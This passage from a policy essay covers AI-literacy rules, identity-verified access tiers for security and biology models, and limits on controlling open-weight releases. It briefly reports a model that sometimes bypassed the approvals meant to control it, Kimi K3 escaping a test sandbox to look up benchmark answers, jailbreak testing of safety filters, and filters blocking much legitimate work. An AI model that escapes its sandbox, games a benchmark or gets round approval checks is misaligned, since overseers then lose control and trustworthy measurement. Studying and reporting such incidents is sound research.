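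The study has a serious weakness, however. The school's timetable determined which classes got the workshop, and the researchers excluded 27 trained pupils who missed the test session. If weaker or less interested pupils were more likely to be absent, the workshop would look more effective than it was. The two-day follow-up was also short. On phishing quizzes, gains seen right after training had disappeared four to five months later.

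A randomised trial at a Chilean university suggests that specific instructions can change how people use AI. Gallegos (2026), in *Guidance Over Adoption*, built a ChatGPT-based study assistant for an econometrics course. He first sent a random third of the students messages encouraging them to use it. Reported use rose by 11 percentage points, but midterm results did not improve. Before the final exam, he sent a random half or so of the students three emails on how to use the assistant as a tutor, with ready-made prompts and advice to verify its answers. Among the 289 students he analysed, the emails raised exam scores by 0.21 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th to about the 58th percentile, and raised the pass rate by 12 percentage points.

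These were real exams with consequences, which makes the result more convincing than one from a quiz about AI. But the trial measured how much students learned, and a student can learn more econometrics without getting better at noticing when an AI is wrong.

### Training that increases use

Driving lessons led some teenagers to drive sooner, and AI training can similarly lead people to use AI more. In *Training for Technology*, Chen and Bao (2026) randomly assigned 164 law students to take an exam without AI, with optional access to a language model, or with optional access after about ten minutes of training. The training raised the share who used the model from 26% to 41%. Trained students scored 0.27 grade points (about a third of a letter grade) higher than untrained students with access. Access without training didn't improve marks.

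Chen and Bao think the training worked mainly by getting more students to use the model, and less by helping those who would have used it anyway, though their estimates are imprecise. If training raises the number of people who use a tool from 26 in every 100 to 41, each user has to make about 37% fewer mistakes to keep the total the same. The extra use clearly benefited these students, and an employer may well want it. But a rule that requires training could raise both productivity and the number of AI accidents.

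Training can also discourage use where mistakes would be most harmful. Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025), in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, randomly assigned Australian adults without a university education to see an animation, a set of images or neither, and analysed 592 responses. On a five-point scale, people who saw the animation rated their intention to ask ChatGPT higher-risk health questions at 2.42, compared with 3.12 in the control group. Intentions to ask lower-risk questions did not change. If people acted on those intentions, they would use ChatGPT less only for the questions where mistakes are most serious, but the researchers did not track what anyone later asked it.

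### Test scores and mistakes at work

Many evaluations of AI training measure only what people know or how they rate themselves. *Integrating Generative AI Into Clinical Reasoning Education for Medical Students* reports that 139 students rated their own AI literacy at 3.57 before a course and 4.23 after it, with no untrained group for comparison. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) found that trained participants scored higher than untrained ones on an AI literacy scale (55.22 compared with 51.44), but not significantly higher on recognising AI persuasion, the study's main subject.

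Questionnaires like these may be poor measures of behaviour. Clerc and colleagues found that pupils' self-ratings did not reliably predict how they used the chatbot or how well they did. According to Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*, people with more AI literacy overestimated their own performance with ChatGPT more than novices did. The study involved no training, so it can't show that literacy caused the overconfidence. But drivers who learned to handle skids became more confident without becoming safer, so it would be useful for AI trials to measure confidence as well as skill. *Effectiveness of an AI-augmented teacher feedback model* cites research by Waldock and colleagues in which medical students identified errors in AI output with only 56% accuracy, even after learning to evaluate it.

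Invented court cases show that people can know about a risk and still not act on it. Language models sometimes make up cases that sound real, and almost every lawyer has heard of this by now. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) reports that prominent American law firms were filing invented material as late as April 2026. In Kaur v. Desso, a federal case that Thomson Reuters describes, a lawyer admitted he had known that AI tools invent citations. He was rushing to stop an imminent deportation and didn't check his citations. The court fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a course on AI, although a lack of knowledge had not been the problem.

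People may learn more from encountering AI errors than from a course. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) surveyed Indian law students, 71.1% of whom reported no formal training on the ethical use of AI. Students who had come across invented citations several times rated how thoroughly they checked AI output at an average of 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who had never seen one. Careful students may find more fakes, so the survey doesn't show which came first. If experience teaches people to check, courses could plant fake citations for students to find, much as employers send fake phishing emails.

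None of the trials described here counted mistakes that people made at work. The closest is a field study of 91 legal aid lawyers, which AI World summarises. Lawyers who got individual support with AI tools had better outcomes, by their own account, than those who did not. It is still unknown whether a course on AI reduces errors in hospitals, law firms or software companies.

### Arguments over competence rules

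One reason for competence rules is that many AI accidents are honest mistakes that people would have avoided if they had known better. Restrictions and screening do little to prevent these mistakes. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends teaching users what AI systems can and can't do, as one of several remedies. It also suggests giving people plain summaries of how a model is likely to perform, because most users can't interpret a benchmark score.

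Skill with AI also seems to matter. In a randomised experiment, *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) found that people gained most from AI if they were good at getting useful answers from a model and checking them. Their grades and prior knowledge did not predict the gains. The experiment randomised access to AI but not skill, so it doesn't prove that a course would produce the same gains. Anand and Idan recommend short training along with simple standard procedures, and found that a structured aid made people's results less uneven.

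A two-hour workshop takes little of each person's time, but for a company with 10,000 staff it would add up to 20,000 working hours, about 12 years of one person's work. That may be worth it if the workshop prevents one disastrous error, though employers currently have no evidence on how many errors it would prevent.

Critics object that these rules encourage box-ticking. The new Article 4 makes this more likely, since a company can show a record of courses without showing that anyone learned anything. The yearly security course at UC San Diego Health reached nearly everyone and had no visible effect on clicks on phishing links. Guaranteeing a level of AI literacy would require a test, but driving tests have been poor at predicting who will crash. A well-designed test of whether staff can spot planted errors might do better.

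AI also changes quickly, so a course can go out of date within a year. The trials with Pakistani doctors and Estonian pupils used GPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed. Advice about one model's typical errors may be useless for the next. In a two-year experiment at a law school, structured AI training gave students a clear advantage in the first year, but the advantage shrank as the other students became familiar with AI on their own. General habits, such as looking up every citation, should stay useful longer than knowledge of a particular model.

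Competence rules can also shift responsibility from AI companies to users. If a system regularly gives confident wrong answers, its maker can fix the fault once for everybody, while training relies on millions of users each noticing it. The AI Act's timetable adds to this concern, because the literacy duty already applies but the main requirements for high-risk systems don't start until December 2027. Supporters can fairly reply that the Act does include those requirements, and that users will need some skill however good the systems become.

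Stronger incentives don't solve the problem of people relying on wrong AI answers. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment with a model that was usually wrong on the questions asked. People answered 27% of the questions correctly without AI and 9% with it. When the researchers paid them for accuracy, the score with AI rose only to 16%. Fines for lawyers may work better because they are larger and damage a reputation, but they can't help people who are unable to recognize the errors.

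### Which accidents training could reduce

A competence rule is most likely to prevent mistakes that people make out of ignorance and can easily avoid once they know the risk. A public defender may not know that the company behind a chatbot can use what she types to train later models, and she can learn from a single sentence not to paste in a client's confession. Invented citations are similar because anyone can look up a court case in minutes, but Kaur v. Desso shows that people in a hurry may still not do it. An employer could require a second person to check every citation before filing, which would protect a lawyer who knows the risk but forgets to check.

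Training is much less likely to prevent mistakes that look like good work. A doctor has no signal to check a plausible but wrong diagnosis, and checking everything would use up the time the AI was supposed to save. For such mistakes, a more accurate system or having doctors write their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's seems more promising than more training.

Even a course that works could have a small effect overall. Suppose 30 of every 100 AI accidents in a company come from ignorance of this kind, and a course prevents half of them. Total accidents would fall by 15%, but they would return to their original number if staff then used AI about 18% more. The duty to assign competent overseers to high-risk systems can't be tested until it applies, but it may work better because a company can choose a few people, train them for one system and give them time to check its output.

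### Why competence rules don't stop misuse

Article 4 was not meant to stop people who intend harm, and it would be poorly suited to doing so. The duty to train users does not cover someone who uses AI for fraud at home, and an employee who plans to steal from his company would take the same course as everyone else. The training might even make him more capable. Skills that help a nurse, such as checking a model's output and asking better follow-up questions, also help someone writing malicious software, whose attack may fail if he trusts a wrong answer.

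As with guns and flying, a beginner's course probably adds little danger, while advanced training, such as in finding software weaknesses, could add more. Courses can help potential victims recognise scams, but the phishing trials found small effects at best. A provider that checks its customers' identities can refuse some of them or cut them off later, while a company that only trains its staff cannot do this to outsiders.

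## Verified access to hosted AI models

OpenAI and Anthropic run programmes that work somewhat like a licence. Customers who do security or biology work can apply for models that refuse fewer of their requests, and the company checks who they are before granting access. Everyone else uses models with tighter safeguards. The rules are private contracts, but the companies can enforce them because they host the models.

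Verifying users makes sense because an honest request and a malicious one can be identical. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in some code, which could help a programmer fix the code or a criminal break in. Biology has the same problem. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) notes that scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. A filter that checks only the request must either block some honest specialists or let some attackers through.

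### OpenAI's programme for security work

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that could work on its own for hours or days. It had trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials, and ran automated monitors for suspicious activity. These safeguards applied to everyone, and OpenAI accepted that they would sometimes disrupt legitimate work. Customers could reduce the disruption by verifying their identity, at first through an automated check, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Security teams that needed a more permissive model could request an invitation to a smaller programme.

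In April OpenAI added access tiers that unlocked more capability for users who completed more verification. Users in the top tier got GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of OpenAI's model that refused fewer sensitive tasks, such as vulnerability research. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* reports that some security firms had complained about earlier models refusing legitimate questions.

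The programme is now called Daybreak and has two main tiers. Blue is for defensive work, such as analysing malware and checking that a patch works, and individuals aged 18 or over can apply for it. Red also covers authorised attacks that test a system's defences, and normally only businesses can get it. The same tier gives users less extra access as OpenAI's models become more capable. Blue users get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but they get the ordinary safeguards on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, where only Red changes those safeguards. A specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires another approval on top of Red.

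Approval takes effect only after an administrator turns on access for particular staff or projects. The model still refuses some requests, and approved companies may not extend the access to their own customers.

### Anthropic's narrower release

Anthropic began with a much smaller group. In April 2026 it decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public, citing the large jump in capabilities in the model's safety documentation. Instead, it gave the model to selected defenders of important software through Project Glasswing. Axios put the initial group at about 40 organisations, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) put it at about 50. The 150 that joined in June included power, water and health care companies.

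A week later, Anthropic released one new model in two forms, described in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. The public form, Fable 5, had classifiers, separate AI systems that look for possible misuse. When a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user saw a notice. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The other form, Mythos 5, had no cybersecurity safeguards, and only vetted partners could use it. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on both models for 30 days to spot attacks spread over many requests.

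Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for the restricted models under three tiers, set out in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*:

- Defense Access covers work such as malware analysis and is open to individuals and organisations. Individual applicants show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
- Red Team Access is for organisations that carry out authorised attacks. They need more evidence of their work, can give access to at most 75 people, and should wait about two weeks for a decision.
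- Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Anthropic reviews these applications with the US government and allows at most 25 users.

Requests with a stated malicious intent are off limits in every tier, as are extortion and the mass destruction of data.

### Programmes for biology

Both companies run separate programmes for biology because they fear that a model could help someone make a weapon. OpenAI lets vetted organisations use its ordinary models with fewer restrictions. It also offered a specialised model, GPT-Rosalind, to American businesses in April and to eligible organisations worldwide from September, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

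OpenAI's application form, *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, focuses more on the organisation than on the individual scientist. Applicants confirm that they have channels for reporting misconduct, controls against dishonest insiders, and a named person who oversees access. They must report suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours, and they agree to cover third-party claims if someone breaks the terms. In effect, OpenAI relies on universities and drug companies to vet their own staff.

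Anthropic's equivalent is the Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the programme had enrolled its first participants by September, in partnership with the US government. Scientists outside the programme can still use the public models, but an Opus model answers their research questions.

### How close this is to a licence

The table compares three of the programmes with the parts of a licensing regime.

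| Part | OpenAI, security | Anthropic, security | OpenAI, biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | None listed | None listed | None listed |
| Test | None listed | Professional certificates count as evidence for Red Team Access | None listed |
| Screening | Identity, organisation, intended use | Identity, intended use, proof of security work for the higher tiers | Organisation, research purpose, internal controls |
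| Staged permission | Blue, then Red, then GPT-6 Cyber | Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access | Separate approval for GPT-Rosalind |
| Revocation | OpenAI can cut off users or add conditions | Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time | OpenAI can suspend access without a refund |

The tiers match people to the work they do, so newcomers don't have to gain experience on safer tasks first. A testing firm can apply to Anthropic for Red Team Access straight away, and OpenAI lists no minimum time in Blue before Red. In graduated driver licensing, by contrast, beginners move up after a period of driving in safer conditions.

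A driving licence also belongs to one person, whereas these approvals mostly belong to organisations. Anthropic checks the organisation and the employee who applies, and an administrator then decides which colleagues get access. On its Team plan, one approval covers everyone in the organisation, including people who join later and whom Anthropic never checks.

In the harm formula, screening is meant to lower p, the share of people with bad intentions, among those who get the full capability. The ordinary safeguards lower u, the chance of success, for everyone else. Because both measures operate at once, a wrong refusal is less serious than it would be with a gun or a car. An honest applicant whom Anthropic turns down can still use its public models and can reapply after seven days.

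### No required course and almost no test

Neither company lists a course among its requirements. Anthropic comes closest to requiring a test of competence, but only for some applicants to Red Team Access. A company's own testing team can show that its members hold offensive security certificates such as OSCP, which require an exam, or it can submit published research or a redacted test report. An established testing firm can rely on an accreditation. Only small testing firms without one must employ certified testers, and two are enough regardless of how many people share the access.

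The certificates mainly help Anthropic confirm that a firm does this work, and they are weak evidence of its intent. A training course wouldn't change someone's intent to cause harm, as the September 11 hijackers' flight training showed, so not requiring one is reasonable if misuse is the only concern.

Accidents are a better argument for training. A tester with full permission to attack one system might aim the model at another by mistake, or leave it running without enough supervision. In its tests of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found the model could still sometimes bypass the approvals meant to control it. An inexperienced user may not notice when this happens, and a programme that removes refusals also removes some of the protection against such mistakes. Anthropic deals with these risks mainly through rules, such as requiring in-house teams to confirm that someone with authority approves each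 test in advance.

### What is known about results

No published study has measured whether verified access prevents attacks or how much it helps defenders. The companies have released some figures, but most describe the size of the programmes or the behaviour of the filters.

OpenAI said in April that it planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Anthropic had admitted more than 200 companies and governments by June, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*. Neither company appears to have published how many people have applied or how many it has refused. Anthropic said in an earlier version of its *Cyber Verification Program* page that it expected to decline some eligible applicants by mistake, but it gave no rate.

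More is known about legitimate users whom the filters block. Pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports that Fable 5's filters caught almost every biology question at launch, and that AI researchers quickly objected. In August Anthropic narrowed the biology filter, which reduced diverted requests by about 85% in its tests. In September it also changed the cybersecurity filter, and expected about 60% fewer interventions per session in its coding tool. Reductions that large suggest the first filters caught much harmless work. The figures don't show how many malicious requests the filters stopped.

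Even an excellent filter will mostly interrupt honest people, because so few users are malicious. If it interrupts 4% of sessions and one session in 10,000 is an attack, it interrupts 400 of every 10,000 sessions, and at most one of those is an attack. The interruptions usually do little harm to the other 399, since another capable model answers, but the harm is greatest for the biologists and security researchers who have the most to gain from the best model.

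The filters have held up fairly well in tests. Before the launch of Fable 5, outsiders spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that switches off all of a model's safeguards, and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test, and Anthropic thinks preventing them completely is probably impossible. These tests covered only the public model, so they don't show whether the identity checks keep attackers out of the restricted one.

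Neither company seems to have reported any abuse by a verified account. This is weak evidence that there has been none, since only the companies and their customers hold the logs. Small numbers weaken the evidence further. If 200 organisations had access and none abused it, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that the checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

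Evidence of the benefits is mostly anecdotal. Anthropic says that Glasswing partners have secured critically important software, but some security experts told Axios that many of the flaws AI finds are not new or easy to exploit. Benchmark scores measure what flaws a model can find, so they don't show whether anyone fixes them.

The scores show how quickly a restricted capability spreads. In a test of rediscovering known vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.1 scored 78.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, and the publicly available Opus 5.5 scored 81.3% with its safeguards off. Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to American organisations at its launch in September, and Opus 5.5 was on sale by early October. The companies therefore have to keep extending filters and verification to cheaper models, and Anthropic's programme now covers its mid-range Sonnet model.

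### Who decides which defenders get access

Critics object that private companies now decide who may use the best defensive tools. Axios reported that organisations lobbied Anthropic for access in the two months after it announced Mythos Preview. Both companies also sell security products, so some applicants are potential competitors. Anthropic can withdraw access in its "sole discretion", and it offers rejected applicants no remedy except to apply again.

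Fouad Matin, a security researcher at OpenAI, told Axios that nobody should be "picking winners and losers when it comes to cybersecurity". OpenAI's approach is to verify many more people, but the company still decides who qualifies, partly by how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity in general. That test favours large, well-known defenders over applicants such as a town council that only wants to protect its own network.

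OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) names 17 organisations, of which eight are banks or investment firms and most of the rest are large technology or security companies. OpenAI says it wants to learn from firms with world-class security, and it has set aside $10 million in credits for teams with fewer resources. Anthropic has a $35 million fund for open-source software, whose maintainers are often volunteers. Credits help people who can't afford to use a model, but not freelance testers, who can't apply for the top tiers at either company.

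Another option is to give people a model's results without access to the model itself. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes products that run Mythos 5 in the background and return only a list of flaws or a suggested patch. Users of these products can't ask the model to write an attack. This resembles the rule in some countries that only professionals may apply paraquat, and the products could reach small organisations that would never pass a review. A list of flaws can also help an attacker, so it matters that Anthropic limits its own scanning tool to code the customer owns.

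Foreign defenders are in the weakest position. On 12 June 2026, days after the release of Fable 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny both new models to all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic cut off every customer to ensure compliance. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials believed someone had found a way to bypass the safeguards. Anthropic said the demonstration it saw found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find.

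*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government first restored access for more than 100 American companies and agencies, then lifted the controls on Fable 5 about two and a half weeks after imposing them. Anthropic then agreed to give federal authorities its new models for testing before release.

The episode weakens the argument that governments would necessarily be fairer gatekeepers than companies. The order came without details of the security concern, and nationality is a crude way to identify attackers. Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a process set out in law, with clear, technical criteria. The same standard could reasonably apply to companies' own decisions about who gets access.

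### Stolen accounts and dishonest insiders

Verification depends on the security of approved accounts, because an attacker who can't pass the checks may try to take over the account of someone who has. Fake accounts are already common on ordinary services, and Anthropic says that rivals trying to copy its models have used thousands of them.

The companies respond with technical controls. Anthropic requires organisations with Red Team Access to use phishing-resistant logins, such as a physical security key, and will require them for Defense Access from 15 December 2026. OpenAI accepts requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from approved network addresses. These measures should protect accounts better than another phishing course. However, Anthropic lets applicants attest that they have the controls, so some of the protection depends on applicants' honesty.

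A dishonest insider is harder to stop because he has a real identity, a real employer and a legitimate reason to use the model. Logs might reveal him afterwards, but businesses dislike handing over their data. Anthropic is introducing a system in which customers store the records themselves and, by default, carry out any human review. This is better for privacy, but a corrupt security team could end up reviewing its own alerts.

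### A study that would measure the effects

Anthropic says high demand is delaying its Red Team reviews, so some qualified organisations already have to wait for access. For a trial, it could approve these organisations first and then give them access in random order over six months. Researchers could then compare those with access to those still waiting, as the Safer Births trial did with health facilities in Tanzania. The main outcomes should be the number of serious vulnerabilities fixed and the time each fix took. Reviewers who don't know which organisations had access should judge which vulnerabilities are serious.

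This comparison would measure the benefits of access but not the effect of screening, because every organisation in it has passed the checks. Giving the restricted models to unscreened people would be reckless. Instead, the companies could use the same detector to log attempts at abuse on verified and ordinary accounts, and have reviewers judge each alert without seeing the account type. But abuse is rare. If one ordinary account in 1,000 and one verified account in 2,000 tried something serious in a year, the study would need about 47,000 accounts of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

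Fake applications would give an answer sooner. With the company's consent, an independent body could submit applications from invented firms and under borrowed identities, along with applications from genuine small security firms. It could then measure the share of fake applications accepted and the share of genuine ones refused. About 400 applications of each type would be enough to estimate both rates to within five percentage points.

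The company can't tell from its logs what refused attackers do next. They may turn to another provider or to an open-weight model, which no provider can cut off. To find out, researchers would have to combine records from several companies with police and insurance reports of real attacks.

The same trial could test whether training adds anything. Staff at half of the approved organisations, chosen at random, would practise on a simulated network before getting access. Researchers would then count accidents in both groups, such as testing a system without permission or disrupting a live service.

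## Openly released models after download

Verified access works only while the company hosts the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that a developer who releases the weights permanently loses the ability to monitor the model's use, control who has access, withdraw the model, or repair its safeguards.

### Which parts of a licence survive

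After release, most parts of a licensing regime work only where an organisation stands between the user and the model.

| Part | Who can still apply it | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Anyone can offer a course | Nobody can make a private user take it |
| Test | An employer, for its own staff | People running their own copy take no test |
| Screening | A company that hosts a copy, for its customers | People it refuses can download the weights or try another host |
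| Staged permission | A host or an employer | A download gives the whole model at once |
| Revocation | A host or an employer can close an account | Nobody can recall a copy |

The largest open models are too big for most people to run, so most individuals will use them through companies that host them. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, the download page for a leading Chinese model, lists 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. A law could therefore reach many users by requiring hosting companies to check their customers, as American law requires of licensed gun dealers.

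Screening by hosting companies would also leave gaps. An attacker with some money can rent servers and run a model on them, and small models need no host at all. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that fits on a phone and works without a signal. No company could screen the users of such a model, because it runs entirely on their own phones.

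An employer that runs an open model on its own computers can train staff, decide who gets an account and read the logs, much as it could with a hosted model. These measures help prevent accidents at work but not at home.

A ban also works less well on a model than on a pesticide. After South Korea banned paraquat, the stock in shops and on farms gradually ran out. Copies of a model don't run out, so a ban after release would stop some new downloads but leave existing copies usable.

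### Licence terms that forbid harmful uses

Developers can attach conditions to the weights. Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose safety filter users could delete, came with a licence that forbade uses such as exploiting children. Terms like these work on people and companies that the developer can find and that have something to lose. A company's lawyers may stop a product that would break the terms, and the developer can sue a business or ask a website to take down a modified copy.

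Mozilla gives an example where such terms have a fair chance of working. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori under a licence meant to keep the recordings with the communities that gave them. The most likely violators are technology companies, which are easy to locate and have legal departments.

Licence terms probably won't deter someone planning a crime. The developer can't see what happens on a private computer, so it would rarely learn that anyone had broken the terms. And a person willing to risk prison for fraud is unlikely to worry about a lawsuit over a licence. A licence could also require every user to be competent, but nobody would check.

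Restrictions on use also have drawbacks. Mozilla lists the Open Source Initiative's criteria for open source, which forbid discrimination against fields of endeavour, so a model whose licence rules out certain uses doesn't qualify. A vague ban on hacking could also deter careful security testers but not criminals.

### A course for ten million users

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an open model has 10 million users, and 1 in 100,000 of them, or 100 people, intend harm. Suppose also that all the other 9,999,900 take a two-hour course, which is far better attendance than any voluntary programme achieves. If these users would otherwise have one accident per 1,000 people a year, and the course cuts accidents by 10%, it prevents about 1,000 of 10,000 accidents a year.

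If 100 people each attempt an attack every year with a 10% chance of succeeding, they carry out about ten successful attacks a year whether or not other users take a training course. If the course also attracts 10% more users, including attackers, there are likely to be about 11.

Whether the course looks worthwhile depends on how much harm each accident and each attack causes. If each accident costs $1,000, the course saves $1 million a year. If each attack costs $10,000, the attacks cost $100,000 in total and accidents are the bigger problem. If each attack costs $10 million, the attacks cost $100 million and the course's savings are a very small share of the total.

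The course also takes 20 million hours of people's time, or 20,000 hours for each accident it prevents. That is too much time to spend avoiding a $1,000 mistake, so a course for everyone makes sense only if it is very short or the accidents are serious. Realistic attendance would also shrink the benefit. Only 3% to 16% of young British drivers used the free safety measures that researchers offered them, and at 16% attendance the course would prevent about 160 accidents.

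### Can the model make up for a lack of skill?

Most of the 100 people wouldn't know how to do much damage, and this is part of what limits them. If an AI model supplies the missing skill, their chance of succeeding, u, rises, and training everyone else can't lower it. Researchers have tested whether AI supplies this skill by giving some novices access to AI and others only the internet.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked for eight weeks on five tasks that together resembled the work of making a virus. The researchers randomly gave about half of them the leading AI models, with the classifiers that block misuse turned off, as well as the internet. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%)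 completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The relative risk was 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial doesn't rule out a large effect in either direction.

The other results lean towards a modest benefit. People with AI succeeded more often in four of the five tasks. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it. Because so few people finished, the researchers combined all the tasks in a further analysis and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, though the interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62.

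Everyone in the trial took four hours of training in how to use AI before random assignment, so a lack of basic training doesn't explain the small benefit. The models often gave wrong answers on a task that called for technical analysis, and the novices struggled to get accurate ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study with ten people, was too small to settle the question. It suggests that attempts will often fail at the points where people, AI and equipment meet, and that someone could control the risk there. Laboratories and suppliers can still screen people who want equipment or materials, whatever model those people have downloaded.

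AI helped much more with biology on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, studied 57 novices on eight sets of problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. They randomly assigned 47 to work with or without AI, and the other ten alternated between the two. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting information with dangerous uses, despite the models' safeguards.

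The AI models often did better alone than the novices did with them, so the novices' lack of skill with AI was holding them back. Training could remove that obstacle for an attacker too. But if people can hand the whole task to the model, their skill matters less, and so does any rule about their competence.

Hacking needs no laboratory work, so a model can do more of it. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial for AISI that tested how much AI helps less skilled attackers. The trial had 157 participants and ran from September 2025 to January 2026. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that the harder challenges were very difficult for novices and for technically skilled people who used 2025 chatbots. Since then, AI agents, which carry out tasks themselves, have made some of those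 challenges accessible to anyone who can install Claude Code, a publicly available coding agent. RAND adds that AI may also help defenders, which tests of attack skills alone can't measure.

Some open models can now attack a simple network with little human help. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, an earlier model from Moonshot AI, on a simulated company network (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In one of ten attempts, it completed the whole 32-step attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours. On average it reached step 17, while the most capable American models reached 28.5. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. The simulation gave the model a way in and had no defenders, so a real company would be harder to attack.

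*Beyond Automation* (2026) suggests that people still matter against harder targets. An AI agent working alone failed to get a foothold on any of the internal machines. The researchers also ran a trial with 40 people in matched pairs, randomly choosing one person in each pair to use AI and banning the other from using it. They chose an open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, partly because it supports authorised testing without frequent safety interruptions, which would also make it attractive to attackers.

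Skill with AI can partly replace knowledge of security. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) found that people with little experience of such contests but strong AI skills got competitive scores, while people with moderate experience who were new to AI solved few challenges. The study did not assign these skills at random, so the difference may arise because people who are good with AI learn faster.

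All these trials tested models that are already old. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends a new round of trials every six months. It also warns that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate AI's effects outside a study.

### How long a withheld model stays out of reach

A developer has the most control before release, and its simplest choice is to keep the weights private. The benefit depends on what people can already download. If the withheld model would have let ten of the 100 people succeed, and the best free alternative lets eight succeed, withholding it prevents two attacks.

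Several groups have measured how far open models trail closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared general ability by looking for the first public closed model to match each open one. Mozilla used data on the length of tasks that AI models can complete. AISI tested hacking skills, and Barry did the same for the research group Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

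| Source | What it compared | Leading open model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 3 |
| Raschka | General ability, American models only | Amazon Ergo | About 6 |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks completed | Several | About 4.4 |
| AISI | Hacking tests | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 |
| Barry | Hacking index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

Open models seem to lag further in hacking than in general ability, though the studies use different tests and dates. AISI put the hacking gap at 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, and its newer estimate is lower. But the newer estimate came before any open model had matched the large jump that closed models made in April 2026, so the gap could widen again. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

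Withholding a model therefore delays the spread of a capability by a few months, unless other developers also withhold theirs. AISI regards those months as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses. That may be long enough to patch important software but is probably too short to develop a vaccine.

In a staged release, the developer hosts the model and watches how people use it before publishing the weights. Moonshot did a brief version of this twice. It launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI published their assessment on 23 July. Moonshot later hosted Kimi K3.1 Pro for 12 days before releasing the weights on 4 November.

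The worst faults can be found in twelve days, but defenders need longer to act on them. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that K3 drew scrutiny in August, when it escaped a test sandbox, a closed-off environment, to look up a benchmark's answers online. Once the weights are public, a developer can fix a fault like that in its next model but not in the copies people already have.

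Unlike graduated driver licensing, staged release gives everyone full access on the same day, including the people who mean harm.

### Removing dangerous material from training

A developer can also weaken a model before release by leaving dangerous material out of its training, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company noticed its model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws during training. It traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed both and kept ordinary coding tasks.

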